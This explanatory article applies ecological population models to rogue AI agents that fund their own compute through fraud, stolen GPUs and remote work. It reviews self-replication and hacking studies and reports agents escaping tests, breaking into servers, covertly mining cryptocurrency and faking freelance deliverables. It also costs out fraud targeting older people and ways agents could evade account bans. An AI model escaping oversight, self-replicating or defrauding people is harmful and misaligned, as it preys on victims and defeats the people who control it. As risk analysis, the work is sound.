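# Competition among rogue AI agents for compute, fraud income and paid work

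## What rogue agents would compete for, and the ecology of competition

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks an action, such as running a command or sending an email, reads the result and picks the next one. A rogue agent is an AI agent that acts and obtains resources outside the control of any responsible human. It still has running costs, because a language model needs processors with a lot of memory, usually graphics processors (GPUs), and someone has to pay for them or steal their use. Researchers have asked since at least 2023 whether agents could meet these costs by themselves. That year, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for the abilities to acquire resources, make copies and cope with novel challenges. Two years later, Black, Stickland and colleagues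 built RepliBench, a set of tests that divides the problem into obtaining resources, getting a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) out of their owner's control, making copies on new computers, and staying on those computers for long periods. The five leading models of the time managed many of the components but posed no credible threat of replicating.

Suppose two rogue agents both make money by persuading people to put money into invented investment schemes, and both spend it on GPUs rented by the hour. Even if they have never communicated, each makes it harder for the other to operate. A victim who has sent her savings to one agent has nothing left to send the other, a bank that learns to recognise one agent's script will probably block the other's as well, and when both want GPUs in the same week, the price rises for both. Switching to honest work wouldn't solve this,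 since two agents posing as freelance programmers would bid for the same jobs.

Two competing rogue agents might limit each other's growth, which would help defenders. But they might also divide the victims between them and take more in total than either could alone. One might drive out the other and take over the whole market, or they might join forces if that took fewer resources than competing. For about a century, ecologists have studied how competition plays out without bargaining, and their equations are a reasonable place to start.

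### Instances, lineages and niches

What to count is less obvious for software than for animals. An instance is one running copy of an agent. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, use a similar unit. They count active AI systems, not machines, processes or calls to a model. A controller with a dozen subagents is one unit if the whole acts as one system. Copying weights to a new server adds nothing to the population until the copy runs and can help to add more. This rule guards against inflated counts, since a single agent could leave files on hundreds of machines.

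A lineage is all the instances that descend from one ancestor by copying or modification. They may share weights, goals or both. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, considers agents like OpenClaw, in which an open-source framework uses a language model for reasoning and a small set of text files defines the agent. Such an agent can reproduce by copying the text files, which is far easier than getting a frontier model's weights out of a company. Its descendants could share a goal while running on several companies' models, and two lineages with opposed aims could run on identical downloaded weights. Competition depends on whose growth an instance works for, so the text files may be a better guide to lineage than the weights.

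A niche is the set of resources and conditions on which a lineage can keep itself running. Hardware alone suggests there would be more than one niche. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out in Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* that today's most capable models need massive data centres and that very little of the world's computing equipment could host them. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tried small models on cheap household devices, including off-brand Android TV boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got itself running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tested. A lineage on TV boxes and a lineage on data-centre GPUs would hardly compete for machines, but they might still compete for the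 same fraud victims.

### What people have observed by late 2026

Much of the year's news coverage used "rogue" both for agents that break rules during a task and for agents that keep themselves running. Sourbut (2026) makes finer distinctions in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*. Agents have broken into other people's systems and out of confinement, while full escape and infiltration as an insider remain hypothetical, though perhaps close. In the best-known case, in July 2026, agents in internal security tests at OpenAI reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In testing by Britain's AI Security Institute, models from Anthropic and OpenAI tried to trick real people into inserting malware into an open-source project, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*.

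Skeptics object to calling any of this rogue. Vishal Misra of Columbia University told Gulf News that the OpenAI agents did what their training rewarded, in a sandbox with very lax security, and Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne attributed the Hugging Face attack to negligence. Whether or not the agents were rogue, they provide little direct evidence about competition, because they were working on tasks that people had set, in tests that a laboratory had started. An agent whose laboratory pays for its processors doesn't need to earn income or compete with other agents for it.

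Some cases are harder to classify. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* describes an earlier case in which an experimental agent, built by scientists with links to the Chinese cloud company Alibaba, left its testing confines and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Mining produces income, but an agent supports itself only if it spends that income on its own upkeep. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, October 2026) describes a malicious agent that searches for exposed language models and recruits other agents into a cryptomining operation. If a criminal group directs it and keeps the coins, it is malware that contains a language model, and the group is the competitor. It would fit the definition of a rogue agent only if nobody controlled it.

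Laboratory work has gone further than anything documented outside the lab. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, describes a prototype virus from the University of Toronto and partner institutions that uses AI models to break into computers and then runs those models on the captured GPUs. Live Science reports that in a separate experiment on hacking and self-copying, the end-to-end success rate rose from 6% to 81% within twelve months for Anthropic's best models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's. Zhou and Freeman found that models of 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them, while GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests. If the historical trend continues, small models would match that by the end of 2026, and their population might then double in a matter of days.

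Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says in Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) that running a small model on cheap televisions does not amount to a security crisis. That seems a fair description of the present. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* attributes the November 2026 outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation authority to a capacity problem, a software bug and the installation of a router, though the outages had prompted talk of an escaped superintelligence. As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly documented a population of rogue agents that earns enough to cover its costs, let alone two that compete, so everything that follows about their rivalry is theory or analogy. Thickstun's point about scarce hardware does not make the theory irrelevant, because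 if few machines can host a capable model, rival lineages would soon be competing for the same ones.

### Growth up to a ceiling

Take one lineage on its own. If every instance could always find another victim and another GPU, the lineage would grow exponentially. The simplest way to build in scarcity is the logistic equation, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst published in 1838:

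dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

N is the number of instances, t is time, and dN/dt is how fast N changes. The growth rate r is what each instance adds per unit of time when resources are plentiful. K is the carrying capacity, the largest number of instances that the resources can keep running. The term in brackets is the fraction of that capacity still free.

A lineage that doubles every week when unchecked has an r of about 0.1 per day. If K is 1,000, the lineage adds about one instance a day when it has 10. Growth peaks at 25 a day when it has 500, then slows to nine a day at 900 and stops at 1,000. K depends on both the size of the market and the lineage's break-even level, which is the income per instance at which the lineage neither grows nor shrinks. A lineage with a lower break-even level can sustain more instances on income from the same victims.

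The logistic equation gives no advantage to numbers: a lineage of two grows as surely as a lineage of two hundred. Crawley and Tanaka build their model around exactly that advantage. Their equation is

τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

All N units work together to get into new computers, in attempts that last τ on average. An attempt succeeds with probability p(N), and success adds an average of κ new units for each existing one. During the same period, a fraction μ of the units disappears because defenders find them, their credentials expire or their budgets run out. The population grows when p(N) is greater than μ/κ. Since pooled work raises the chance of success, a small group can shrink where a large group of the same agents would grow. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after the zoologist Warder Clyde Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group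 than alone. In one of Crawley and Tanaka's illustrations, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time but need to succeed 20% of the time to keep their numbers steady, and the population must exceed about 463 agents to grow.

The paper uses made-up values and does not claim that any real population is near such a threshold. It also holds κ constant, which assumes that computers, credentials and systems to recruit never run short. Its model therefore has a lower threshold but no upper limit on population, whereas the logistic equation has only an upper limit. A real lineage would probably have both, and competition affects both.

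### Two lineages under one ceiling

Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, working separately in the 1920s and early 1930s, extended the logistic equation to two populations that draw on the same resources:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(1 − (N₁ + α₁₂N₂)/K₁)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂(1 − (N₂ + α₂₁N₁)/K₂)

The subscripts mark the lineages, so N₁, r₁ and K₁ are the number of instances, growth rate and carrying capacity of lineage 1. The new symbols, α₁₂ and α₂₁, are competition coefficients. The first is how much one instance of lineage 2 reduces the room for lineage 1 to grow, compared with one more instance of lineage 1, and the second is the same thing in the other direction. A coefficient of 0 means no effect, and a coefficient of 1 means that an instance of the other lineage reduces the room for growth as much as one more instance of the same lineage.

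Let K₁ be 1,000 and K₂ be 800, perhaps because instances of lineage 2 need more income to keep going. Suppose first that both coefficients are 1, meaning the agents defraud the same people and rent the same machines. Lineage 1 can then grow while the total number of instances is below 1,000, but lineage 2 can grow only while it is below 800. Once the total passes 800, lineage 2 shrinks and lineage 1 keeps growing until lineage 2 is gone. Growth rates do not change this result. If lineage 2 doubles every day and lineage 1 every month, lineage 2 will fill the market first and may hold most of it for a long time, but lineage 1 will still replace it because a market with 800 instances has room for 200 more of lineage 1.

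With both coefficients at 0.5, the lineages overlap only partly, as they might if lineage 1 worked mostly in English and lineage 2 mostly in Spanish. Lineage 1 settles at 800 instances and lineage 2 at 400. Lineage 2's 400 instances take up 200 of lineage 1's 1,000 places, and lineage 1's 800 instances take up 400 of lineage 2's 800 places, so neither can grow further.

At a competition coefficient of 1.5, each rival instance harms a lineage more than one of its own does, and the winner depends on the starting numbers. If lineage 2 is established with 800 instances, it takes up the equivalent of 1,200 places for lineage 1, which has only 1,000, so a few newcomers from lineage 1 die out. An established lineage 1 shuts out lineage 2 in the same way. The equations have a balance point at 160 instances of lineage 1 and 560 of lineage 2, but a small disturbance sends one lineage to its full capacity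 and the other to zero. Growth rates matter in this case because the faster-growing lineage is more likely to become large first.

| Both coefficients | Lineage 1 | Lineage 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 800 | 1,800 |
| 0.5 | 800 | 400 | 1,200 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 1.5 | 1,000 or 0 | 0 or 800 | 1,000 or 800 |

In the row for 0.5, competition keeps each lineage below the size it would reach alone, and lineage 2 loses half its size. But the total of 1,200 is larger than either lineage's own capacity. If every instance takes the same amount from its victims, the public loses a fifth more than it would to lineage 1 without a rival. The same pattern holds for other capacities when the two coefficients are equal. The total at balance is then (K₁ + K₂)/(1 + α), which in this example exceeds 1,000 whenever α is below 0.8. That limit is K₂ divided by K₁, and both lineages survive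 only below it. So any rivalry mild enough for both to persist leaves more agents running than the stronger lineage would reach alone.

The effect of competition depends on the comparison. Two lineages in wholly separate niches would reach 1,800 agents, so competition has cut the total by a third. Compared with a world containing only lineage 1, however, the arrival of a competitor made things worse. The second comparison seems more natural for a defender deciding how much to worry about a further escape.

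If lineage 2 needed at least 463 instances to sustain itself (an Allee threshold), as in Crawley and Tanaka's illustration, it could not stay at 400. It would shrink to zero, and lineage 1 would grow to 1,000. Scarcity would raise the threshold further, since it lowers κ. Lineages that depend on pooled effort may therefore be easier for a rival to eliminate than the plain Lotka-Volterra equations imply.

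Lotka and Volterra also gave their names to a pair of equations for predators and prey. *A Study of AI Population Dynamics with Million-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) simulated up to millions of learning agents in these roles and found that their numbers followed those equations. It shows that simulated learners can produce orderly population dynamics, but it does not test competition because the agents interacted as predators and prey.

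### Competitive exclusion, and why plankton seem to escape it

In *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), the Russian biologist G. F. Gause reported an experimental counterpart to exclusion with both coefficients at 1. He grew two species of the single-celled *Paramecium* in tubes with a regular ration of bacteria. Each species did well alone, but *P. aurelia* displaced *P. caudatum* when they were grown together. In later experiments Gause paired *P. caudatum* with *P. bursaria*, and both persisted, one feeding mostly on bacteria in the open liquid and the other on yeast at the bottom. Garrett Hardin summarized the rule as "Complete competitors cannot coexist" in "The Competitive Exclusion Principle" (1960), the paper that gave it its usual name.

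Under the competitive exclusion principle, two populations limited by exactly the same single resource cannot both persist in constant conditions. This result depends on several assumptions. Both populations can reach all of the resource, and conditions stay constant long enough for the losing population to die out. Nothing selectively removes members of the winning population, no newcomers arrive from elsewhere, and neither population changes its habits. Hardin admitted that observation could neither prove nor disprove the principle in the ordinary sense, because a biologist who finds two species living together can always look for some difference between them.

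G. Evelyn Hutchinson described the most famous difficulty for the competitive exclusion principle in "The Paradox of the Plankton" (1961). A lake may hold dozens of species of microscopic algae, all living in the same stirred water and needing light and the same few nutrients. Under the principle, a handful should have displaced the rest long ago. Hutchinson's preferred explanation was that conditions change too fast for this to happen. If exclusion takes about as long as a season, the change of season gives another species the advantage before the losing one is gone. Later ecologists added several other explanations. Competition for three or more resources can make populations oscillate without ever settling. Water that looks uniform has patches, and a species that dies out in one can return from another. Grazers and viruses can harm the most common species most, which leaves room for rarer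 ones.

Most of these have plausible counterparts in software, and they make a single winner less likely than the α = 1 row suggests. Software vendors patch flaws and cloud providers tighten identity checks, so a method that makes money now may stop working within months. The internet is also a very patchy environment. Defenders may act as the grazers, because a large lineage produces more samples for analysts to study and more complaints to the police. Crawley and Tanaka note that their loss rate μ could rise with population size for similar reasons. If so, enforcement against the largest lineage could help smaller ones survive. This is a guess from the analogy, and it would fail where one signature catches every lineage.

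### Using things up and locking rivals out

Ecologists distinguish two kinds of competition. In exploitation competition, rivals harm each other only by using up what they both need, as when two fraud agents take money from the same savers. Interference competition involves direct action against a rival, as when an agent breaks into a server, deletes another agent's files and patches the vulnerability it used to get in.

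The Lotka-Volterra equations combine resource consumption and interference in α, but the size of the coefficients hints at which is at work. If GPUs are the only scarce resource, and an instance of lineage 2 uses two while an instance of lineage 1 uses one, then α₁₂ is 2 and α₂₁ is one half. Consumption of a single shared resource cannot push both above 1. When each lineage harms the other more than it harms itself, as in the 1.5 case, either they compete for several resources or they are actively doing damage. Interference therefore most readily produces a market in which whoever arrives first stays.

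Interference also provides the strongest case that competition could protect victims. Suppose lineage 2 sabotages lineage 1 and gets little sabotage in return, so that α₁₂ is 1.2 and α₂₁ is 0.5. Both survive, with 100 instances of lineage 1 and 750 of lineage 2. The total of 850 is below the 1,000 that lineage 1 would have reached undisturbed. Fighting between rogue agents could therefore benefit the public, but this requires a rival that is good at sabotage and comparatively poor at filling the capacity it frees. The sabotage may also harm the machines' owners in ways that a count of instances does not capture.

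### Where software departs from the analogy

Several groups have tried to derive practical measures of AI risk from this theory. In *The Ecology of AI Risk*, Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026) use population and ecosystem models to derive three indicators for assessing the risks of AI applications, with AI governance in mind. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) ask regulators to assess how far a deployed system has acquired the properties needed to evolve. These measures are only as good as the match between agents and organisms, and competing lineages of agents differ from those of organisms in at least three ways.

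Agents can copy themselves exactly. Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), which compares dangerous agents to an invasive species, bases its argument on Lewontin's conditions for natural selection: variation, inheritance, and differences in reproductive success that result from the variation. Perfect copies do not vary, so selection can act between lineages but not within one. The copies may not stay perfect for long. In Anthropic's tests, instances of a small model read notes left by earlier instances, and the success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*. Animals do not inherit what their parents learned in this way, and a lineage that does could improve faster than selection alone would allow. The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks biologists have overstated how near this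 brings anyone to open-ended evolution. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) answers that self-copying already opens the way to an "ecosystem scenario" of uncontrolled evolution, but allows that AI may be only at the first steps.

Exact copying also changes competition within a lineage, because instances with identical goals need not compete with each other. The coefficient α, which compares a rival's effect with a sibling's, assumes that siblings do compete. One instance could shut down to free a GPU for a copy better placed to use it, or the whole lineage could stop growing at half its capacity and save the surplus income for a bad month.

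The equations also treat α as a constant, but an agent can change its niche on purpose. A species under pressure from a competitor shifts its diet over many generations, if at all, while a fraud agent that struggles to find English-speaking victims can start writing in Portuguese the same afternoon. Switching like this pushes α towards 0 and the total towards 1,800, which benefits both lineages and harms everyone else. An agent can also imitate a rival that is doing well, which pushes α up towards 1. It is hard to tell from theory which tendency would prevail, but it probably depends on how many profitable niches there are and how quickly the good ones become known.

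Two lineages that can write to each other could also bargain. They could divide the victims by country or agree to merge, pooling their resources under one set of goals or one decision-maker. An Allee threshold would give small lineages a strong reason to consider merging. On Crawley and Tanaka's illustrative figures, two separate groups of 300 agents would both decline because each falls short of the 463 it needs, while a single collaborating group of 600 would grow. Whether agents with different goals could trust such an agreement is a separate question. In the Lotka-Volterra framework, a merger replaces two equations with one rather than changing a coefficient. The merged lineage could at least keep the same 800 and 400 instances running and save whatever resources the two had used to compete with each other.

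## How many agents could stolen compute, fraud and remote work support?

The examples so far gave two lineages room for 1,000 and 800 instances because those numbers keep the arithmetic simple. For real agents, the carrying capacity would depend on two kinds of resource. Compute is an input, while fraud and paid work are sources of the income that pays for it. Whichever runs out first stops the growth, so K is the smaller of two numbers:

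K = min(C/c, Y/m)

C is the number of GPUs the agents can obtain, and c is the number each instance needs. Y is the income they can obtain per hour, and m is the cost of running one instance for an hour. Agents that can obtain 10,000 GPUs and need two per instance have enough hardware for 5,000 instances. If their income covers only 3,000, they can run 3,000, and finding more GPUs won't increase that number. If it covers 8,000, they are limited to 5,000 by their hardware, even if they commit more fraud. The formula works for a single lineage, or for all rogue agents together if C and Y are their combined totals.

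Stolen compute affects m in the formula. A lineage that steals half its GPUs and rents the rest pays about half as much per instance, so the same income supports twice as many. A lineage that steals all of them hardly needs income. Theft doesn't change c, because a stolen GPU can run no more instances than a rented one.

### Which agent survives on the least

In *Resource Competition and Community Structure* (1982), the ecologist David Tilman set out a rule for competition over a single scarce resource. Each population has a resource level, which Tilman called R*, at which its growth balances its losses. Above that level the population grows and uses up more of the resource. The population with the lowest R* can keep growing after its rivals have stopped, which pushes the resource below the level they need. Researchers can measure R* for each population on its own, but they can usually measure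 competition coefficients only by putting the rivals together. Tilman tested the idea on two freshwater algae that both need phosphate and silicate. *Asterionella* won when phosphate was scarce and *Cyclotella* won when silicate was scarce. Both persisted when each ran short of a different nutrient.

For rogue agents, the resource level is income per instance, and R* is the level at which an instance breaks even. In a purely illustrative example, a pool of fraud victims yields $1 million an hour, which all instances share equally. Each instance of agent A costs $2 an hour to run, and each instance of agent B costs $3. Alone, A would stop growing at 500,000 instances, when each earns $2 an hour. B alone would stop at about 333,000.

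Suppose B arrives first and fills the market, so that each of its instances earns $3 an hour and spends $3. A few instances of A then arrive. They also earn $3 but cost only $2 to run, so they spend the spare dollar on more GPUs. By the time there are 400,000 instances in total, each earns $2.50, so each A instance still makes 50 cents an hour while each B instance loses 50 cents. B shrinks to nothing and A grows to 500,000 instances. This is the exclusion result for two lineages that fully overlap. The lineage with the larger capacity wins because its instances cost less to run.

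Once B has filled the market, the victims lose $1 million an hour at every later stage of this contest. If the pool is fixed, rivalry changes who takes the money and how many agents run, but it doesn't reduce the losses. It may reduce what the winner can save. Without a rival, A could stop at 250,000 instances, spend $500,000 an hour running them and keep the other $500,000 for other purposes, such as attacks on defenders. But each instance would then earn $4 an hour, enough for B to enter at a profit. To keep B out, A needs at least 333,000 instances, which leaves it no more than about $333,000 an hour. If a rival's running costs were nearly as low as A's, keeping it out would leave A almost nothing.

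Running cost should be compared relative to income, because some agents earn more than others from the same victims. If an instance of B took twice as much as an instance of A, B would spend $1.50 to get as much fraud income as A gets for $2. B would then win and settle at about 333,000 instances. A more expensive model can therefore displace a cheaper one, even if its lineage has a smaller capacity.

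### How much fraud there is to share

Victims reported losses of $20.877 billion to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) in 2025, 26% more than the year before, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Cyber-enabled fraud made up $17.7 billion of this, or about $2 million an hour, so the illustrative pool above is not absurdly large. Investment fraud caused the largest losses ($8.6 billion), followed by business email compromise ($3 billion), in which criminals pose as a supplier or an executive to redirect a payment. Fake technical support took $2.1 billion and romance fraud $929 million. All of these depend on persuasive messages, which language models write easily.

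The true total is larger because many victims never report, as CyberScoop points out. To correct for this, the US Federal Trade Commission estimated in a 2024 report that Americans might have lost as much as $158.3 billion to fraud of all kinds in 2023. In *How Do Crypto Flows Finance Slavery?* (2024), John Griffin and Kevin Mei followed cryptocurrency payments instead of complaints. They traced more than $75 billion, paid over about four years, to scams that combine a false friendship with a false investment. That is around $18 billion a year worldwide for one type of fraud, or twice what the FBI recorded for all investment fraud in 2025.

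Rogue agents would get only part of this money. Human criminals already compete for it, and anyone who steals it loses some to the people and exchanges that launder it. The FBI's first count of complaints involving AI offers a rough guide to a plausible share. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports 22,364 such complaints with losses of nearly $893 million, equivalent to 5% of losses from cyber-enabled fraud. People presumably directed most or all of this AI-related fraud. Rogue agents that kept 5% after laundering would make about as much as victims now report losing to it.

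Fraud losses also fall heavily on older people. Americans aged 60 and over reported $7.7 billion in losses, about 60% more than in 2024, according to AARP's *New FBI Report*. Lineages that independently looked for the best targets would probably converge on older people's savings, so their targets would overlap more than the number of fraud types suggests.

### Whether honest work pays

The Remote Labor Index is the best public evidence on whether an agent could earn a living as a freelancer. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI gave AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators then compared the results with the work a paid professional had delivered, and an agent's score is the share of projects on which it did at least as well. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that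 the best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% within eight months. Its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 41.3% in November 2026, roughly double the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Hinchcliffe (2026) in *The Looming Labor Cliff*.

These scores allow a rough profit calculation. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts the total value of the index's 240 projects at a little over $140,000, or about $583 each on average. The evaluators allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project. If clients pay only for acceptable work, an agent with a 15.8% success rate earns an average of $92 per attempt and loses money whenever it spends more than that. At 41.3%, it earns $241. An agent that spends $150 per attempt needs a success rate of about 26% to break even, and agents seem to have passed that rate during 2026.

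Using the average price is reasonable because the Center for AI Safety found that success rates were no lower on projects that had taken people longer. A rogue agent could also do better than the average by bidding only for the kinds of work it is good at, or by cheating. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it had built was untextured and malformed. The evaluators noticed, but a hurried client might have paid.

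However, an agent in a benchmark does not have to find clients, prove its identity or build a reputation. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its employees. Anyone can pay for Fable 5.2 and sell its work legally, and competition among such sellers could push the average price of a task towards $363, at which a 41.3% success rate just covers costs of $150 an attempt. By Tilman's rule, a legal seller would then displace a rogue agent, which has to pay for hiding as well as for the same model. Stolen compute is the main thing that could reverse this.

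The freelance market is small compared with fraud. Clients spent about $4 billion through Upwork, one of the largest freelance marketplaces, in 2024, and 1% of that is $40 million. Agents could also earn money from ordinary remote jobs. North Korea already places IT workers in such jobs under false names, and a United Nations panel estimated in 2024 that they bring in $250 million to $600 million a year. Agents would have to deceive employers in much the same way, so $600 million a year is a reasonable ceiling for their income from these jobs.

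### Which machines suffice, and what they cost

A model's size determines what hardware it needs. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 of 32 AI systems tested at Fudan University could make a working copy of themselves. The smallest successful models had about 14 billion parameters and could run on a personal computer. Success rose with size, from 10% of attempts at 14 billion parameters to 70% at 123 billion. However, the researchers had given the systems access to the destination machine, and both the source and destination were containers on a laboratory server.

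In the hacking and self-copying experiment mentioned earlier, the nonprofit Palisade Research required agents to break in before they could copy a model. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model that fits on one Nvidia A100 GPU, produced a working copy in 33% of the attempts that it did not refuse. A larger Qwen model, which needed two H100s, a newer type of GPU, succeeded 19% of the time. The frontier models tested copied the larger Qwen model rather than themselves, because only Anthropic and OpenAI have their weights. Each target was a web application with a single easy flaw, no defences and login details stored where the agent could find them, and the prompt named the target. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside such tests would be finding reachable, vulnerable servers with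 GPUs. Few servers on the open internet have suitable GPUs.

The Toronto-led virus partly overcomes that obstacle because it can also use machines without a GPU. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) ran it on an unmodified open-weight model that fits on one A100. Copies on machines without GPUs sent their reasoning requests to copies on machines with GPUs. Over seven days, the virus spread to an average of 20 of the 33 machines on a simulated company network. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, none ran active defences, and captured GPUs outside the network did the reasoning at the start. The experiment shows that one GPU can support agents on several machines, but it can't show how many real machines such a virus would capture.

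Agents could also rent GPUs instead of breaking into systems that have them. Air and colleagues put the price of an A100 at $1–2 an hour and of two H100s at $5–8. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the prices posted by 75 providers, and its November 2026 median for the group of GPUs that includes both types was $1.60 an hour. H100s alone cost more. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), a guide from the GPU marketplace Akash, gives a range of about $2 to $12 an hour and a median near $3.39. At that median, an instance with two H100s costs about $6.78 an hour.

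An agent with spare GPUs could also use them to mine cryptocurrency. ROME, an Alibaba-linked agent, mined cryptocurrency while it was still in training. According to its developers' report, *Let It Flow*, it opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted GPUs from its own training to mining, although it had not been instructed to do either. A cloud firewall flagged the activity. Mining makes sense mainly on stolen machines, because GPU owners would mine themselves if that earned more than renting their GPUs out. But a stolen GPU used for mining isn't running an instance of the agent, and mining earns little, so it helps only a lineage that has more machines than it can use.

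### Low, middle and high cases

The number of GPUs that rogue agents could obtain is the least documented input. Guan and colleagues note that the two classes of GPU they used have shipped in the millions over four years. The table assumes that five million GPUs can run a capable open-weight model and that rogue agents steal or rent 0.2%, 2% or 5% of them. It applies the rental price to every instance and leaves out the cost of accounts, phone numbers and storage. Fraud income is what remains after laundering.

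| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud losses per year | $17.7 billion | $17.7 billion | $158.3 billion |
| Share that rogue agents keep | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Remote work income per year | $0 | $40 million | $600 million |
| Total income per hour (Y) | $20,000 | $106,000 | $1.9 million |
| Running cost per hour (m) | $6.78 | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| GPUs obtained (C) | 10,000 | 100,000 | 250,000 |
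| GPUs per instance (c) | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Instances that income supports (Y/m) | 3,000 | 66,000 | 4.7 million |
| Instances that hardware supports (C/c) | 5,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| **Carrying capacity (K)** | **3,000** | **66,000** | **1 million** |

Money is the tighter limit in the low and middle cases, and hardware is in the high case. The results differ by a factor of more than 300, which is too much for the middle column to serve as a forecast. It does show that supporting tens of thousands of instances would not require unprecedented fraud. The high case matches the million rogue AIs in a published scenario, but it relies on favourable assumptions in every row.

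Changing one input at a time in the middle case, and leaving the others alone, shows how much each of them matters.

| Input changed | K at its low value | K at its high value |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs per instance, and so running cost | 16,000 | 264,000 |
| Share of fraud that agents keep | 15,000 | 100,000 |
| GPUs obtained | 10,000 | 66,000 |
| Remote work income | 63,000 | 100,000 |
| Fraud losses | 66,000 | 100,000 |

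The hardware that each instance needs affects the result most because it appears in both halves of the formula. An agent that needs a quarter of a GPU can run four times as many instances on the same hardware or the same income as one that needs a whole GPU. Each of the other inputs raises only one of the two limits, so the other limit soon caps K. A ninefold increase in the fraud pool raises K only from 66,000 to 100,000, at which point the GPUs run out.

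This input is also hard to estimate. A server can process requests from many agents at once, and an agent waiting for a victim to reply needs no processor. Four agents per GPU may be a cautious assumption for email fraud. Twenty per GPU would raise the high case to five million. The number of instances also becomes a worse measure of harm as c falls, since twenty agents taking turns on one GPU may do little more than one agent that has it to itself.

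### Three ways to run an agent

The table treats all instances as alike, but they would probably fall into at least three groups, depending on the hardware available. Lineages built on large models are likely to be the most skilled, but they can run only on scarce data-centre GPUs.

Lineages that use small models can run on far more machines. Qwen3.6-27B fits on a high-end consumer graphics card, according to Air and colleagues, and the household devices in Anthropic's tests are cheaper still. The difficulty for these lineages is earning anything with a weaker model.

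The third group consists of agents like OpenClaw, which have only text files to copy and pay a company for access to a model. Copying one takes seconds, whereas copying the larger Qwen model involves moving about 119 gigabytes, and each replication in the Palisade experiments took 30 to 60 minutes. These agents can also use the best commercial models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million tokens (fragments of text) that the model reads and $40 per million that it writes. An agent that reads 500,000 tokens an hour and writes 20,000 would pay $4.80 an hour. That is three times the cost of renting an A100, so the agent would have to earn three times as much to break even, unless it used a stolen account.

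Its greater weakness is that the company can see its requests and close its accounts. A ban on one recognisable pattern could stop every instance in a lineage within hours. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models this kind of risk, in which instances fail together because they share weights or infrastructure. In its framework, selection favours whatever grows fastest over the long run once such failures are counted. This can reverse the result of the break-even rule, because the cheapest agent wins only if conditions stay steady for long enough. For example, a lineage that grows by 20% a month for eleven months and loses 90% of its instances to a ban in the twelfth ends the year about a quarter smaller than it began. A costlier lineage that grows by 5% a month and escapes such bans ends the year 80% larger.

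A lineage could protect itself by using several companies' models, or by switching to a downloaded open-weight model after a ban. Once it switched, companies could no longer stop it by closing accounts, but it would need GPUs and would compete for them with the other two groups.

Tilman's algae suggest that groups using different hardware could coexist on the same victims if each group is short of a different resource. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the fraud pool is $1 million an hour and a large-model instance takes 16 times as much of it as a small-model instance. The large-model lineage can find hardware for only 50,000 instances, while the small-model lineage can find as many machines as it needs at 50 cents an hour each. The small-model lineage expands until each of its instances earns exactly 50 cents an hour. Each large-model instance then earns $8 an hour, so the 50,000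 of them take $400,000, and the remaining $600,000 supports 1.2 million small-model instances. If the large-model lineage then found hardware for 125,000 instances and could run each for less than $8 an hour, it would take the whole pool and the small-model lineage would die out. The scarcity of data-centre GPUs may therefore leave room for weaker agents as well as limiting the strongest ones.

### Pools that shrink and grow

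All of these calculations assume a fixed amount of available income, but that amount shrinks as victims and the people around them learn. In the example of agents A and B, suppose that each running instance generates enough warnings, news stories and complaints to remove $1 an hour from the pool, so that N instances leave $1 million minus N dollars. A now breaks even at 333,000 instances instead of 500,000, and B breaks even at 250,000 instead of 333,000. A still wins, but the public loses about $667,000 an hour instead of $1 million. Learning reduces the number of instances each lineage can support, but it doesn't change which lineage wins if people learn equally fast about both.

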